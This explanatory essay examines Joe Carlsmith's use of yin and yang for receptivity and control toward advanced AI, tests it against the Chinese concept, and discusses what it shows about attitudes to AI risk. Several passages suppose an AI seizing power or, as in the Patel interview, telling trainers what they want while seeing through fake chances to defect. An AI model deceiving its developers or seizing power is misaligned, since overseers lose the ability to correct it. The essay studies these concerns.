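# Yin and yang as terms for control and receptivity toward advanced AI: how well the analogy holds

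## What do yin and yang mean in Joe Carlsmith's essays on AI?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses yin and yang to describe two attitudes that people can take toward what lies outside them, including advanced AI. By yang he means activity and control, and by yin he means receptivity and letting go. He uses the terms throughout "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", a series of ten essays published between January and June 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The terms come from Chinese thought, where they first named the shaded and sunlit sides of a hill and later came to stand for complementary aspects of things and processes.

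Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and wrote the series while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*, he focused there on existential risk from advanced AI. Much of that subject concerns alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue aims that people intend or would endorse. In November 2025 he announced that he was moving to the AI developer Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

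Carlsmith was already worried about AI when he wrote the series. He credits the worry largely to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings helped make AI risk a public issue and helped form the rationalist community around the online forum LessWrong. But he was troubled by the philosophy that often comes with the worry. In his introduction to the series, he writes that some strands of the discussion can lead toward "ever-greater yang", in which people who begin by mistrusting an AI with alien values may end up wanting to control the whole future. He is criticizing where these ideas tend to lead, whether or not Yudkowsky himself follows them that far. He also warns readers not to treat a judgment of the ideas as an estimate of the danger, and notes that people don't need much philosophy to be upset if advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone.

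Carlsmith published *Gentleness and the artificial Other* on 2 January 2024, *Deep atheism and AI risk* on 4 January and *When "yang" goes wrong* on 8 January. The next four essays are about power among agents who want different things. Carlsmith discusses the economist Robin Hanson's charge that people who fear AI "other" the AIs, and asks whether the same mistrust should extend to fellow humans. He also defends liberal tolerance as a way of living with differences in values, and answers C. S. Lewis's argument that shaping the values of future people can amount to tyranny. *On green* and *On attunement* followed in March, and *Loving a world you don't trust* closed the series in June. That October, Carlsmith summarized the main thread in a lecture at Stanford.

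### The pair and its definition

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith introduces yin and yang while asking what spirituality could be without belief in a creator God. He describes a broad duality between activity and receptivity, doing and not-doing, controlling and letting go, and relates it to the old opposition of hawks and doves, or hard and soft. He says he will often call the two sides yang and yin because, from looking at Wikipedia and reading the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, he has the sense that these terms in Chinese cosmology point at "something similar".

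Carlsmith offers no further derivation. In a footnote he mentions that yang is associated with the masculine and yin with the feminine, but says he will not emphasise this. He adds that his usage need not capture the full traditional meanings, such as the links to temperature and to light and dark, and invites readers to treat it as "somewhat stipulative". A stipulative definition states how one writer will use a word, without claiming that others use it that way.

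Carlsmith applies the pair broadly. He describes the world we are born into, which we did not make and cannot fully control, as a yang that is not our own, toward which we must be at least partly yin. He borrows the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's idea that a human being is both a creature (yin) and a creator (yang). In politics, he treats the tension between top-down order and bottom-up freedom as a variant of the same duality, with tyranny at one extreme and anarchy at the other. He also finds yin in the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change.

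### Trust, and its refusal

Carlsmith's first large example of yin is religious devotion. He writes that bowing, worshipping, resting and receiving are all yin, and that trust goes with them because yin is the attitude "that opens, and lets in". People who open themselves in this way can get hurt, but if reality were fundamentally good, that would matter little and they could relax. Carlsmith says that when he talks with people who do not worry about AI, he sometimes feels himself release a tension he had not noticed. He wonders how much more he would release if he learned that the whole universe was in good hands.

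Carlsmith calls the opposite conviction "deep atheism". An ordinary or "shallow" atheist denies that an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God exists. A deep atheist also does not trust Nature, or intelligence as such, to turn out good by itself. Nielsen (2025) later took up the concept in *Notes on deep atheism* as a stance of distrust toward the universe.

Carlsmith gives an argument for mistrusting Nature. If a perfect God made everything, there is some presumption that whatever exists is good. Without God, that presumption goes, and the fact that something exists is no longer a reason to think it ought to. Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine shaking a box of sand. For someone who values only sandcastles, the result will almost certainly be worthless, though indifferent rather than malicious. He grants that the argument depends on what one values, since a person who asks only that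 the sand not suffer can expect to be satisfied. The argument also concerns only what to expect before looking, and evidence can quickly overturn those expectations. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, for example, but evidence can show that a particular one is, as with the car Carlsmith owns.

Intelligence helps an agent discover facts and reach goals, but in Yudkowsky's view it does not supply the goals. A very capable machine might therefore have no goal except making paperclips, the standard example in this literature, and more thinking would not change that. Some moral realists, who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's wishes, would expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover those truths as it discovers mathematics. In Carlsmith's account, a deep atheist might see that hope as faith in God transferred to Mind.

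Yudkowsky's view leads in practice to a call to yang. He says that the rescuer has no rescuer, "no mother and no father, only nothingness above". If nobody is looking after the world, people must do it themselves, which Carlsmith says requires responsibility, agency, creation and vigilance, among other things. In the third essay, Carlsmith extends this reasoning to the wish to control everything.

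### Openness to evidence

Carlsmith suggests that deep atheists are wholeheartedly yin perhaps only in how they form beliefs. Rationalists prize "scout mindset," the motivation to see things as they are and not as one wishes they were. A scout tries to receive the world, and even a slight push toward the preferred answer would be yang and would spoil the result. This is somewhat restful, since a scout has no position to defend, but it also leaves the scout exposed, because the truth might be as horrible as the evidence allows. Carlsmith quotes the Zen teacher Hakuin on having to let go of the edge of the cliff in order to see.

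Scout mindset and worship are both open to what comes in, but a worshipper trusts that it will be good, while a scout has no such guarantee. Carlsmith points out that scouts may still trust a parent or an institution whose record supports it. He thinks Yudkowsky sometimes confuses the questions of openness and trust by treating a disagreement about how reliable someone is as a failure to face facts. Constant vigilance also has downsides, and the bare possibility of danger does not show that they are justified.

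### The man who trusted bears

Carlsmith had already given an example of the danger of yin in the first essay. Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist, spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in an Alaskan national park. He filmed them at close range, petted them and talked to them. He refused to use bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. In *Grizzly Man*, a documentary about Treadwell, Werner Herzog says he sees no kinship and no mercy in the bears' faces, "only the overwhelming indifference of nature".

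One of the men who cleaned up the site thought Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects the opposite problem with AIs, which may wear human costumes because developers train them to seem human and because an AI might have its own reasons to appear more human than it is. He still thinks Treadwell was right to approach bears gently, as fellow creatures, even though they do not return the regard, and he thinks some AIs may be fellow creatures too. He also does not accept Herzog's picture of a blank, dead-eyed killer as a general guide, since an enemy soldier has fears and a family. His happier example is Craig Foster, the filmmaker of *My Octopus Teacher*, who visited a wild octopus every day until she would rest on his chest, though Foster had little to fear from an octopus.

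### Green and attunement

So far, yin has appeared mostly as an alternative to control or as a risk. *On green* tries to explain its appeal, using the five colours of the card game Magic: The Gathering, which Carlsmith adapts freely. White stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green is harder to sum up. He connects it with nature, tradition, humility and health, and says it is, at its core, a certain kind of yin. One of his models is Ogion, a wizard in Le Guin's fiction who once calmed an earthquake but lets the rain fall on him.

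Carlsmith says that people with other outlooks tend to translate green into their own terms. Those who prize knowledge take it as a warning against remaking an ecosystem they do not understand. Those who think in moral rules take it as a demand to respect the rights of other beings, and those who think about power take it as advice to stop wasting effort on what they cannot change. He accepts all of these as part of green. But the readings based on knowledge and power tie yin to ignorance or weakness, and Yudkowsky expects AGI to reduce both enormously. This raises the question of whether a civilisation with far more knowledge and power would still have any use for yin.

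Carlsmith gives several reasons to value yin, or receptivity. The first is respect. Casually felling an ancient redwood for lumber seems wrong to him, although he doubts that the tree is conscious, finds talk of its rights strained, and admits he cannot say clearly what makes the act wrong. He is surer that receptivity matters for joy. We usually love someone we cannot fully grasp and who can surprise us, and wonder, surfing and dancing with a partner also require something we do not fully control. A future in which people could design their lovers might lose some of this. His image of a better future is a garden, where the gardener combines yang and yin by planting and weeding but also letting things grow.

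Carlsmith still has reservations about green. He thinks it often leads to over-modest ambitions and too much reverence for the way things are, and that the wrong sort of green could lead the future badly astray. He is most troubled by appeals to Nature for guidance. Anything people do is also part of nature, including cutting down the redwood, so they cannot decide what to do by appealing to nature in the widest sense.

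Carlsmith cares most about the part of green he calls attunement, which he defines in *On attunement* as "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world". He gives the example of the novelist Zadie Smith, who for years heard Joni Mitchell's singing as noise. That changed during a visit to the ruins of Tintern Abbey, and the same songs now move her to uncontrollable tears. Carlsmith observes that in such experiences the facts often stay the same, but the person takes in how much they matter.

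This gives yin a role in ethics. Carlsmith argues that the kind of rationality Yudkowsky teaches offers a lot of guidance on reaching goals but very little on which goals are worth pursuing for their own sake. Much of Carlsmith's own sense of what matters came from moments of attunement. He doubts that these moments prove moral realism, but he trusts them more than most of his desires, including stronger ones such as hunger and pride. He also reports a friend's fear that people who see themselves as machines for pursuing arbitrary preferences may build AIs that can ask only what they want and never what is good. Carlsmith is less confident in moral realism than his friend, but he has a similar fear that the future will lose attunement.

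### Loving without trusting

By June, Carlsmith thought the balance needed correcting. *Loving a world you don't trust* opens with praise of yang, including seriousness, discipline and strength, and of the benefits of growth and technology. He says he brought in Treadwell at the start of the series to keep in view "the costs of the wrong yin". He returns to an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in anger after his nineteen-year-old brother died, and calls it perhaps the best thing Yudkowsky has written. Carlsmith thinks that some things, such as smallpox, are simply bad, and that nobody has to find them sacred or profound. He also describes visiting the Second World War memorial in Washington, where each of four thousand gold stars on a wall stands for a hundred American dead. "It's not a yin thing," he writes, and adds that he doesn't want to forget.

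Carlsmith accepts most of what deep atheism holds about trust. He calls something trustworthy if it can be "counted on to end up good", or "safely taken as an object of yin", and he does not think Nature or bare intelligence generally qualifies. But predicting how something will behave does not settle how to feel about it. A parent can love a five-year-old without handing over the family finances, and a hiker can carry bear spray without seeing the bear's eyes as dead.

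To develop this idea, Carlsmith uses the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's distinction between father love, which measures a child against a standard, and mother love, which stays engaged when the child falls short. Both parents may make the same predictions about the child. Carlsmith finds a similar loyalty in G. K. Chesterton, who compared acceptance of the universe to patriotism and argued that the more miserable a place is, the less one should abandon it.

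Carlsmith also sees some yin in love and forgiveness, because they involve a refusal to turn away, and they don't require the trust that he withholds from the universe. His example is a scene in Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*, after the lawyer Roy Cohn has died of AIDS without repenting of anything. A man who hates Cohn says the Jewish prayer for the dead over his body, joined by the ghost of Ethel Rosenberg, whom Cohn helped send to the electric chair, and they end the prayer by cursing him. Carlsmith admires the scene because neither of them loses sight of what Cohn was, though he concedes that forgiveness comes more easily once the enemy has lost.

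Carlsmith wants people to use both yin and yang in dealing with AGI, in proportions that suit the case at hand. He gives no general formula for those proportions, and he distrusts talk of "balance" in the abstract. He admits that he has left many of the hardest questions unaddressed.

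## Where does this use fit the Chinese concept, and where does it distort it?

In his footnote, Carlsmith sets aside yin and yang's traditional associations with temperature, light and dark, which his argument hardly needs. But Chinese writers also used the pair to describe how opposites depend on each other and turn into each other, and those ideas are directly relevant to a contrast between control and letting go.

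### The Chinese pair

Yin and yang began as words for sunlight and its absence. Both words appear on oracle bones, which Chinese diviners inscribed more than three thousand years ago. According to the philosopher Robin Wang's entry *Yinyang (Yin-yang)* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the words at first described natural conditions such as the weather and were unconnected. A dictionary of about 100 CE still defines yang partly as the south side of a mountain and yin partly as the north side. The two words first occur together in the *Book of Songs*, in a verse about someone looking at a hill's sunny and shaded slopes.

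The entry also suggests that people came to think of yang as movement and yin as rest because farmers went out to work when the sun rose and came home when it set. Carlsmith's contrast therefore has some basis in early usage.

Later writers applied the pair to processes of every kind. In the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle, yin and yang are two of six kinds of qi, or vital energy. A line in the Great Commentary, an early appendix to the *Yijing* (*Book of Changes*), reads "One [time] Yin, one [time] Yang, this is the Tao" in the New World Encyclopedia's version. The Tao (also Dao), or Way, is the course that things follow. The line describes yin and yang alternating, like day and night, and does not sort things into two kinds.

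The standard text of the *Daodejing*, the Daoist classic, names yin and yang only in chapter 42, where all things carry yin and embrace yang, and reach harmony through qi. Other chapters that readers often cite for the power of yin use different words. Chapter 28 advises the reader to know the male but keep to the female. In chapter 43 the softest thing in the world overcomes the hardest, and chapter 78 gives water as the example. Connecting these chapters with yin is natural, but it is an interpretation.

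### Wang's six relations

In *Yinyang* (2012), Wang identifies six relations between yin and yang, which often hold at the same time: opposition, interdependence, mutual inclusion, interaction, complementarity and transformation. *Understanding of Yin Yang* (Wang, 2013) explains all six more briefly. Many popular accounts instead treat yin and yang as two lists of qualities, with darkness, softness and passivity on one side and brightness, hardness and activity on the other, which Wang considers far too simple. Carlsmith's usage fits some of the six relations much better than others.

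This use fits the Chinese concept best in its treatment of opposition. Wang argues that every yin-yang distinction begins with a difference, and that this makes the pair useful for strategy, because people succeed by being more yin or more yang depending on the context. Carlsmith reaches almost the same conclusion about AGI at the end of his series.

The use also fits the Chinese idea of complementarity fairly well. Wang's example is the description in the *Rites of Zhou* of how to make a wheel hub. The wood has a dense, strong yang side and a looser, softer yin side, and the wheelwright uses fire to make the yin side as strong as the yang side, so that the wheel keeps its shape as it wears. Carlsmith's image of the future as a garden is similar, as is his praise for Lincoln's second inaugural address, which he says he likes partly because it is both gentle and firm.

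The fit is looser when it comes to interdependence. The *Gui Guzi*, a classic of strategy, compares yin and yang to the closing and opening of a door. Wang explains that a door that never opened would be a wall, and one that never closed would be an empty space. Carlsmith notes only in passing that the joys of yin and yang "go hand in hand". In the same essay he retells an old story in which God, before the creation, was "pure yang, without any competition". On Wang's account, yang with nothing to relate to makes little sense. But Carlsmith tells the story because God gives that position up. God was too alone, and love required other beings who were free to turn away. The story starts with an idea foreign to the Chinese concept but ends close to it, because yang turns out to lack something only others can supply.

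Mutual inclusion means that each side contains some of the other. Summer is the most yang of the seasons, but the yin that will grow through autumn is already present in it. The yin-yang symbol shows this with a dot of each colour inside the other, and Carlsmith prints the symbol next to his definition. Yet he wants no yang in his purest example of yin, the scout's way of forming beliefs. That seems right about the scout's conclusions. But the scout still has to decide what to look for and go and look, which Carlsmith says takes courage, and someone following Wang would count this as the yang missing from his example.

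The last two relations, interaction and transformation, concern change. In interaction, a change in one side changes the other, so traditional Chinese medicine regards too much yin in the body as a sickness of yang. In transformation, each side eventually becomes the other. Wang quotes the *He Guanzi*, an early Daoist text: "Things develop to their extremes and then reverse." By contrast, Carlsmith mainly fears a slide toward "ever-greater yang" that does not itself bring yin back and stops only if people decide to stop it.

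This is Carlsmith's largest departure from the concept, and he could hardly have avoided it. If every extreme reversed on its own, people could wait for an excess of control to correct itself, but he doubts anyone is entitled to that kind of trust in the course of things. An AI that seized power might never lose it. Still, yinyang thinkers did not just wait. Wang writes that they also thought people needed *youhuan*, a constant concern about the future, because some things will always be unknown.

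### Is yin merely passive?

In two classical Chinese passages, yin is yielding but still accomplishes things. Water is soft and takes the shape of whatever holds it, but according to chapter 78 of the *Daodejing*, nothing is better at wearing down what is hard. Kun, the all-yin hexagram in the *Book of Changes*, stands for the earth. In the Great Commentary, the all-yang hexagram begins things and Kun completes them.

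Skilled action can also look like inaction. The Daoist term *wuwei* literally means "non-action", but Daoist writers used it for acting effectively without forcing. A favourite example is the cook in the *Zhuangzi* who has used the same knife for nineteen years without sharpening it, because he guides the blade through the spaces between an ox's joints. When he comes to a difficult place, he slows down and barely moves the knife. He is receptive to the animal's shape even as he cuts it up. Wang finds the general principle in the *Lüshi Chunqiu*, a compendium from about 240 BCE: "not to act is the means by which one acts". The text describes this as using yang to summon yin and yin to summon yang.

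Carlsmith's definition, which puts "not-doing" and "letting-go" on the yin side, leaves much of this out, though his examples restore some of it. He writes that people with a green outlook do act, but tend to look for a "flow" that already exists and ride it, or for keys that turn easily in nature's locks. This is close to wuwei, but he discusses it mainly as a way to save effort, and adds that yin is the only option left where yang is certain to fail. He also lists green's "unambition and passivity" among his main objections to it.

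The difference is clearest in the closing essay, where Carlsmith recalls losing his taste for something he had been writing about yin after a reminder of the world's suffering made him feel what an indifferent universe means. "We are more than enough weak and vulnerable," he writes, adding that we need strength. This treats yin as weakness, whereas in the *Daodejing* softness is often how the weak prevail. He comes nearest to that idea with Elua, a god of flowers and free love who stands for gentleness and cooperation in the series. Carlsmith speaks of Elua's power as well as his virtue, but says we do not yet know how strong Elua is.

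The charge of passivity applies to Carlsmith's definition of yin and to some of his remarks about weakness, but not to everything he calls yin. Openness to evidence is hard work, and attunement takes practice and attention. However, he seldom describes yin as a way of getting something done against resistance.

### Yin in relation to what?

Wang quotes the sinologist Alfred Forke, who wrote that yin and yang "do not mean anything in themselves at all" and only express a relation. In his example, the left hand is yang and the right hand is yin, but both are yang when raised and both are yin when cold. Wang says it would be absurd to argue about whether the right hand is really yin or yang.

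Carlsmith often applies the labels to things in themselves, as when he counts bowing as yin. But when a priest bows to a god while leading a congregation, the same act is receptive toward the god and commanding toward the congregation. Some of Carlsmith's most important passages do treat yin and yang as relational, such as his description of reality as a yang that is not our own. In the closing essay he goes further, saying that we do not really stand apart from the universe and push back against it, because we are part of it and our choices help decide what it is like. The line between the two sides begins to blur there, as we would expect from Wang's account.

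Expressions such as "more yin" and "too much yang", which may seem to turn a relation into a quantity, also have precedents in Chinese writing. In the *Zuozhuan*, too much yin causes diseases of cold and too much yang causes diseases of heat. Dong Zhongshu, a Confucian thinker of the second century BCE, explained a spring drought as too much yang and too little yin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he advised the government to close the south gate, keep men indoors, bring women out in public and have all married couples make love. For floods he recommended closing off yin instead, by having women hide and men appear in public.

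The main difference from the Chinese concept is that, on a single scale from control to letting go, more of one means less of the other. In Chinese medicine, Wang says, a doctor should foster yin and yang together, and yin will not respond to a drug or acupuncture without some yang. Carlsmith's "ever-greater yang" suggests the single scale, but his examples of dancing and gardening do not, because a good dancer can lead firmly and still respond closely to a partner.

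### Le Guin's yin utopia

The passive reading of yin predates Carlsmith. He names Le Guin as one of his two sources for the terms, and in *On green* he cites her 1982 lecture *A Non-Euclidean View of California as a Cold Place to Be* as a call for more yin toward the future. "Utopia has been yang," she said in the lecture, and she described the utopian tradition since Plato as one "big yang motorcycle trip" that was bright, hard, hot and always advancing. She then asked what a yin utopia would be like. Her answer included "weak, yielding, passive, participatory" as well as dark, wet, peaceful and cold.

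Le Guin set out the contrast so starkly because she thought modern civilisation had become so intensely yang that any hope of improving it had to involve a reversal. She also warned that people who try to rebuild the world risk destroying what is already there. Her example was California, where settlers thought the land was wilderness, though every hill and creek already had a name. Carlsmith quotes the warning with sympathy, but he finds her ideal, a society with a modest standard of living that mainly wants to keep itself going, far too modest.

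Even in this lecture, yin involves more than submission. Le Guin borrowed a Swampy Cree image of a porcupine that backs into a crevice to look out safely at an enemy or at the new day. She described the pacifist anarchism of her novel *The Dispossessed* as about as yin as a political ideology can get, and one of its devices is a general refusal by women to bear arms, which would take organisation and courage.

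Le Guin returned to the subject in an essay from her 2017 book *No Time to Spare*, which the magazine Electric Literature reprinted as *Ursula K. Le Guin Explains How to Build a New Kind of Utopia*. "Yang is control, yin acceptance," she writes, which is nearly Carlsmith's definition. But she adds that the two are equal powers, that neither can exist alone, and that each is always becoming the other. In Orwell's *1984*, she argues, yang has crushed yin so thoroughly that yin survives only in the obedience of the masses and their managed delusions. On this view, mere passivity is what remains of yin under total control, and would be a poor guide to yin elsewhere. Le Guin admits that she can only guess how yin works as a power, since every familiar utopia depends on control.

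### What a stipulated term brings with it

Carlsmith has a good defence against much of this. He said openly that he was giving the terms his own definitions, so he can't be accused of mistranslating them. He could also point to Chinese texts. Richard Wilhelm's well-known translation of the *Book of Changes* calls the hexagram Kun "The Receptive", and in its text someone who tries to lead will go astray, while someone who follows will find a guide.

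The usual corrective, that yin and yang are equal partners in a harmonious whole, has support in the Chinese tradition, but only if one chooses among the sources. Wang writes in an encyclopedia entry that the main uses of the pair involve no hierarchy of value. But the Great Commentary opens by calling heaven high and earth low. A chapter title in the collection of writings under Dong's name calls yang exalted and yin base, and elsewhere the collection assigns rulers, fathers and husbands to yang and their subjects, sons and wives to yin. Wang also notes that an early Daoist text, the *Taipingjing*, drew on the interaction of yin and yang to argue against killing infant girls.

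Harmony is also a doubtful summary of yinyang. Wang observes that many accounts go no further than harmony, although people mostly used the pair to get results, such as winning a battle or living longer. She says that in nature as a whole, a short life is probably as harmonious as a long one, and the difference matters only to the people concerned. She therefore treats yinyang as a *shu*, a technique for acting well in given circumstances. Carlsmith's refusal to recommend "balance" in the abstract brings him closer to her reading, though it might look like a break with Chinese thought.

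Carlsmith's readers may hear a recommendation of balance anyway, because the yin-yang symbol shows two equal halves and "too much yang" sounds like a prescription for more yin. Carlsmith knows that appeals to balance can go wrong. He discusses *The Sword of the Good*, a story by Yudkowsky in which a wizard warns that a powerful spell will destroy the Equilibrium of the world. The Lord of Dark, who wants to cast it, answers that wizards talk of Equilibrium only when they "don't want to bother" helping the sick and the starving. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this complaint, but he also notices that the spell would put its caster in a position to rule everything. Whether more yin would be an improvement depends on what people would stop doing, which the word "yin" doesn't specify.

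Carlsmith also struggles to keep to his stipulation. He set aside temperature and light, but when he praises yang in the closing essay, he asks for "more warmth, more light, more strength". He said he would not emphasise gender, but later finds in Fromm's mother love a kind of yin that father love lacks. He does offer "acceptance love" and "assessment love" as substitutes for anyone who dislikes the gendered names. In the same essay he links yang most closely with black, his colour for power. A commenter who is a native Chinese speaker said this felt "really discordant", because the character for yang literally means the sun.

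## What does the contrast reveal about attitudes to AI risk?

Carlsmith uses the terms mainly to explain how mistrust of AI can turn into a wish for total control, a use that owes little to Chinese cosmology. He makes this argument in *When "yang" goes wrong* and, more systematically, in his Stanford lecture.

### From mistrust to control

Carlsmith adds a mistrust of competition to deep atheism's mistrust of Nature and intelligence. He takes it from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which Moloch is the god of uncoordinated competition. Evolution and free markets reward power. Anyone who gives up some goodness for more power gains an advantage over rivals who refuse, so goodness erodes if the competition lasts long enough.

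If nature, competition and intelligence can't be relied on to produce a good future, someone has to steer toward it. In the lecture, Carlsmith asks who that could be. It has to be an agent with the right values, and if there is no objective morality, "right" can only mean one's own values or something very close to them. Small differences in values may matter a great deal. A libertarian and a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, might agree on many of the choices open to a government today, but if each could rearrange every atom in the universe, their ideal worlds might have almost nothing in common. Writers on AI risk call this the fragility of value, and taken far enough, it's a reason not to give even your mother or your best friend control of the universe.

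If AGI made people far less ignorant and weak, as Yudkowsky expects, they would also have less reason to be modest and hold back. It would be harder to argue that somebody else should take control. If people could raise their own intelligence and wisdom without limit, it would hardly matter that Abraham Lincoln was wiser than you. The two of you would differ only in what you cared about, and you would presumably prefer your own values.

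Alexander ends up close to this conclusion. He writes that the only way to stop competition from eroding human values is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe" who will optimise for them. He doesn't expect to be given that role himself, and he would accept a non-human ruler that respected people or at least got along with them. He acknowledges that when everything is coordinated from above "you risk Stalin", but says that without any central authority people stay stuck in every trap created by competition. Carlsmith thinks Alexander chooses to risk Stalin. The gardener in Carlsmith's own image of the future would control far less.

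Yudkowsky often seems to make the same choice as Alexander. He has argued that humanity will survive only if someone uses AI to perform a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips AI systems run on. He says he doesn't advocate this and mentions it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. But Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do.

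The argument is inconclusive, and Carlsmith calls some of the intuitions behind it hazy. It depends heavily on factual questions, such as how badly goodness fares in competition and how well very intelligent agents would coordinate. A person could also share all of its mistrust and still reject the gardener, who would be another powerful agent that nobody has good reason to trust.

### Rivals of the same kind

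Carlsmith notices that people who condemn a power-hungry AI may be describing themselves. In a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, an agent has a "heart", meaning its values, and some power to act on them. Every capable agent seeks more power, because power helps with almost any goal. A paperclip-making machine would seek the resources of other galaxies, and so would people who hope to fill those galaxies with happy lives. On this picture, the only objection to a voracious, relentless AI is that its heart differs from ours.

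The likeness is especially uncomfortable for utilitarians. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to the paperclip-making machine, Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with unlimited power would also have a reason to kill everyone, because the atoms in human bodies could produce more pleasure if arranged differently.

Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky thinks people are really like this. Yudkowsky grants that a nice person trapped in an alien civilisation would not slaughter the aliens to get out. Carlsmith also thinks one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk is the claim that nearly all capable agents will seek power in dangerous ways. An agent that needs few resources, or cares only about the next week, has little reason to fight for control of the universe. And being willing to accept power that came without drawbacks or ethical problems is very different from trying to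 become a dictator.

The symmetry is therefore most useful for testing one's own reasoning. Someone who fears an AI because it would override everybody else's wishes ought to object when humans plan to do the same. That reason to oppose the humans' plan doesn't apply if the person objects only to the AI's goal, such as making paperclips.

### What probabilities leave out

Carlsmith's contrast between yin and yang reveals that people who agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is can still disagree about whom to trust with power. Suppose two people both put the chance that advanced AI kills everyone at ten per cent. One wants a single trusted project to build it first and prevent anyone else from doing so, while the other finds that project nearly as frightening as the AI. Arguments about AI risk often centre on the probability of catastrophe, which can leave this disagreement hidden.

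Warnings about too much yang also draw on experience that a theory of competing agents leaves out. Carlsmith mentions people who tried to fix a partner, plan an economy or design the perfect city, and learned to use a lighter touch next time. People are also suspicious of anyone who seeks power, even for a good cause. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, face this suspicion despite what Carlsmith considers their unusual sincerity. Societies developed individual rights and checks and balances partly because of such experience.

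These lessons may carry over only partly to AI, because they come from dealing with humans, who often want status and money for their own sake, and an AI may have quite different failings. Some transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits with technology, wonder whether planned economies failed only for lack of better AI. Better information might well improve a plan, but it would not by itself stop the people in charge of the plan from abusing it.

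Control over values is a harder case. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined a generation able to decide what all its descendants would value, and called the few who made the decision "the conditioners". Carlsmith thinks people who solved alignment could be in that position, perhaps within this generation. Even if everyone alive took part in the choice, they would be a tiny fraction of the people who had to live with it.

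Developers can't avoid shaping an AI by giving up control, because it has no natural character that would emerge if they left it alone. If they train it carelessly, for quick profit or prestige, it will still end up with some values, and Yudkowsky expects those to be lethal. A call for more yin therefore gives developers limited guidance, though they can consult more widely or leave more room for later correction.

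### Trust needs evidence

Yin and yang help little in deciding how far to trust a particular AI. Carlsmith wrote in *Loving a world you don't trust* (2024) that such questions are best approached case by case, and that general expectations about the universe soon matter far less than the details. In the lecture he warned students not to conclude that AI risk is unreal just because believing in it could justify frightening behaviour. He also told them that the risk is ultimately a technical problem, which depends on how well people can build AI systems, understand them and predict what they will do.

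Good evidence about an AI's motives may be hard to get, as Carlsmith explained in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*. Developers can train a model to say what they want to hear, so its words are weak evidence of how it would choose between plans. They also can't give it a real chance to take over the world and then correct it. Carlsmith asked Patel to imagine an adult whom Nazi children are training to be a good Nazi. The adult would understand what the children wanted and would see through an obviously fake opportunity to defect to the Allies.

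Patel replied that an AI in training is more like a toddler than an adult, and that its trainers can adjust its workings directly. Carlsmith agreed that developers have many tools and said they might well succeed with enough effort. The two disagree about how training shapes a mind, and calling one of them more yang would not help settle it.

These labels are easy to misuse. Calling a plan to license AI developers "too yang" can distract people from whether it would prevent a disaster, and calling an optimist "too yin" has the same effect. Carlsmith complains in a footnote that people often debate top-down and bottom-up control based on mood and prior leanings, when the answer depends on facts. He thinks that building bioweapons in a basement should be illegal and that regulating nuclear weapons is fine, and he says people should follow the same logic for AI if it applies.

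Carlsmith sets out Yudkowsky's reasons and says which he accepts, so he mostly avoids dismissing Yudkowsky's view as a product of temperament. Without a discussion of reasons, calling people yin or yang is just a polite way to call them too passive or too controlling.

### Who counts as yin?

Accelerationists, who want fast AI development with little restraint, are hard to classify. In January 2024 Carlsmith described the extreme form of their view, which he connects with the writer Nick Land, as worship of power, yang and competition wherever they lead. He asked whether someone with this view would still worship strength if the strong ran prison camps, or if the winner were a blight of self-replicating goo. But he thought very few accelerationists would go that far, and that many just like technology and growth or trust bottom-up processes.

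In the October lecture, however, Carlsmith treated trust in competition as a kind of letting go, and so as yin. One reader of the series on LessWrong used the term similarly, siding with yin over yang because he favoured a more hands-off approach to AI development. He accepted that AI was risky but expected the systems of the next few decades to be easier to align.

Accelerationism can be yin in one respect and yang in another, so the two descriptions need not conflict. An accelerationist gives up control of the market, and the market then produces a great deal of activity and power. Worship is yin in Carlsmith's sense, so a person who worships strength is yin toward yang. People who lose their jobs to the resulting machines may not see this attitude as receptive.

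A ban raises the reverse problem. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which has not passed it. Supporters of a ban want humanity to hold back from making something, which sounds yin. But a government would have to enforce the ban against companies that wanted to continue, which is plainly yang. One supporter may want a ban because they think people shouldn't try to remake the world, while another may want people to stay in charge of it forever.

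Carlsmith's own alternative to total control fits the yin-yang scale least well. He calls it "liberalism/niceness/boundaries" and explains it with a thought experiment about kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and fill their own garages and living rooms with boxes of them. Others may think this is a waste, but a liberal would not say that it entitles anyone to take over their garages.

Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip-lovers, who are unusually productive, become the most powerful group without breaking any rules. They leave everyone else secure and well provided for, but turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs greatly from killing people and taking their property, which others may resist with force. Much talk of AIs with the "wrong values" does not distinguish between the two.

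Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He says this lets an element of yin into a person's agency. It doesn't mean submission, since liberal societies need hard power to defend themselves and don't permit torture in private homes. He would extend the same terms to AIs. If people already share the world with AIs that matter morally, he argues, a difference in values is not enough to deny those AIs any influence over it. People can give up some control by respecting others' boundaries while still defending their own.

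### Two cases from 2026

The series predates both of the following cases, so reading them in terms of yin and yang extends Carlsmith's idea and is not his own claim.

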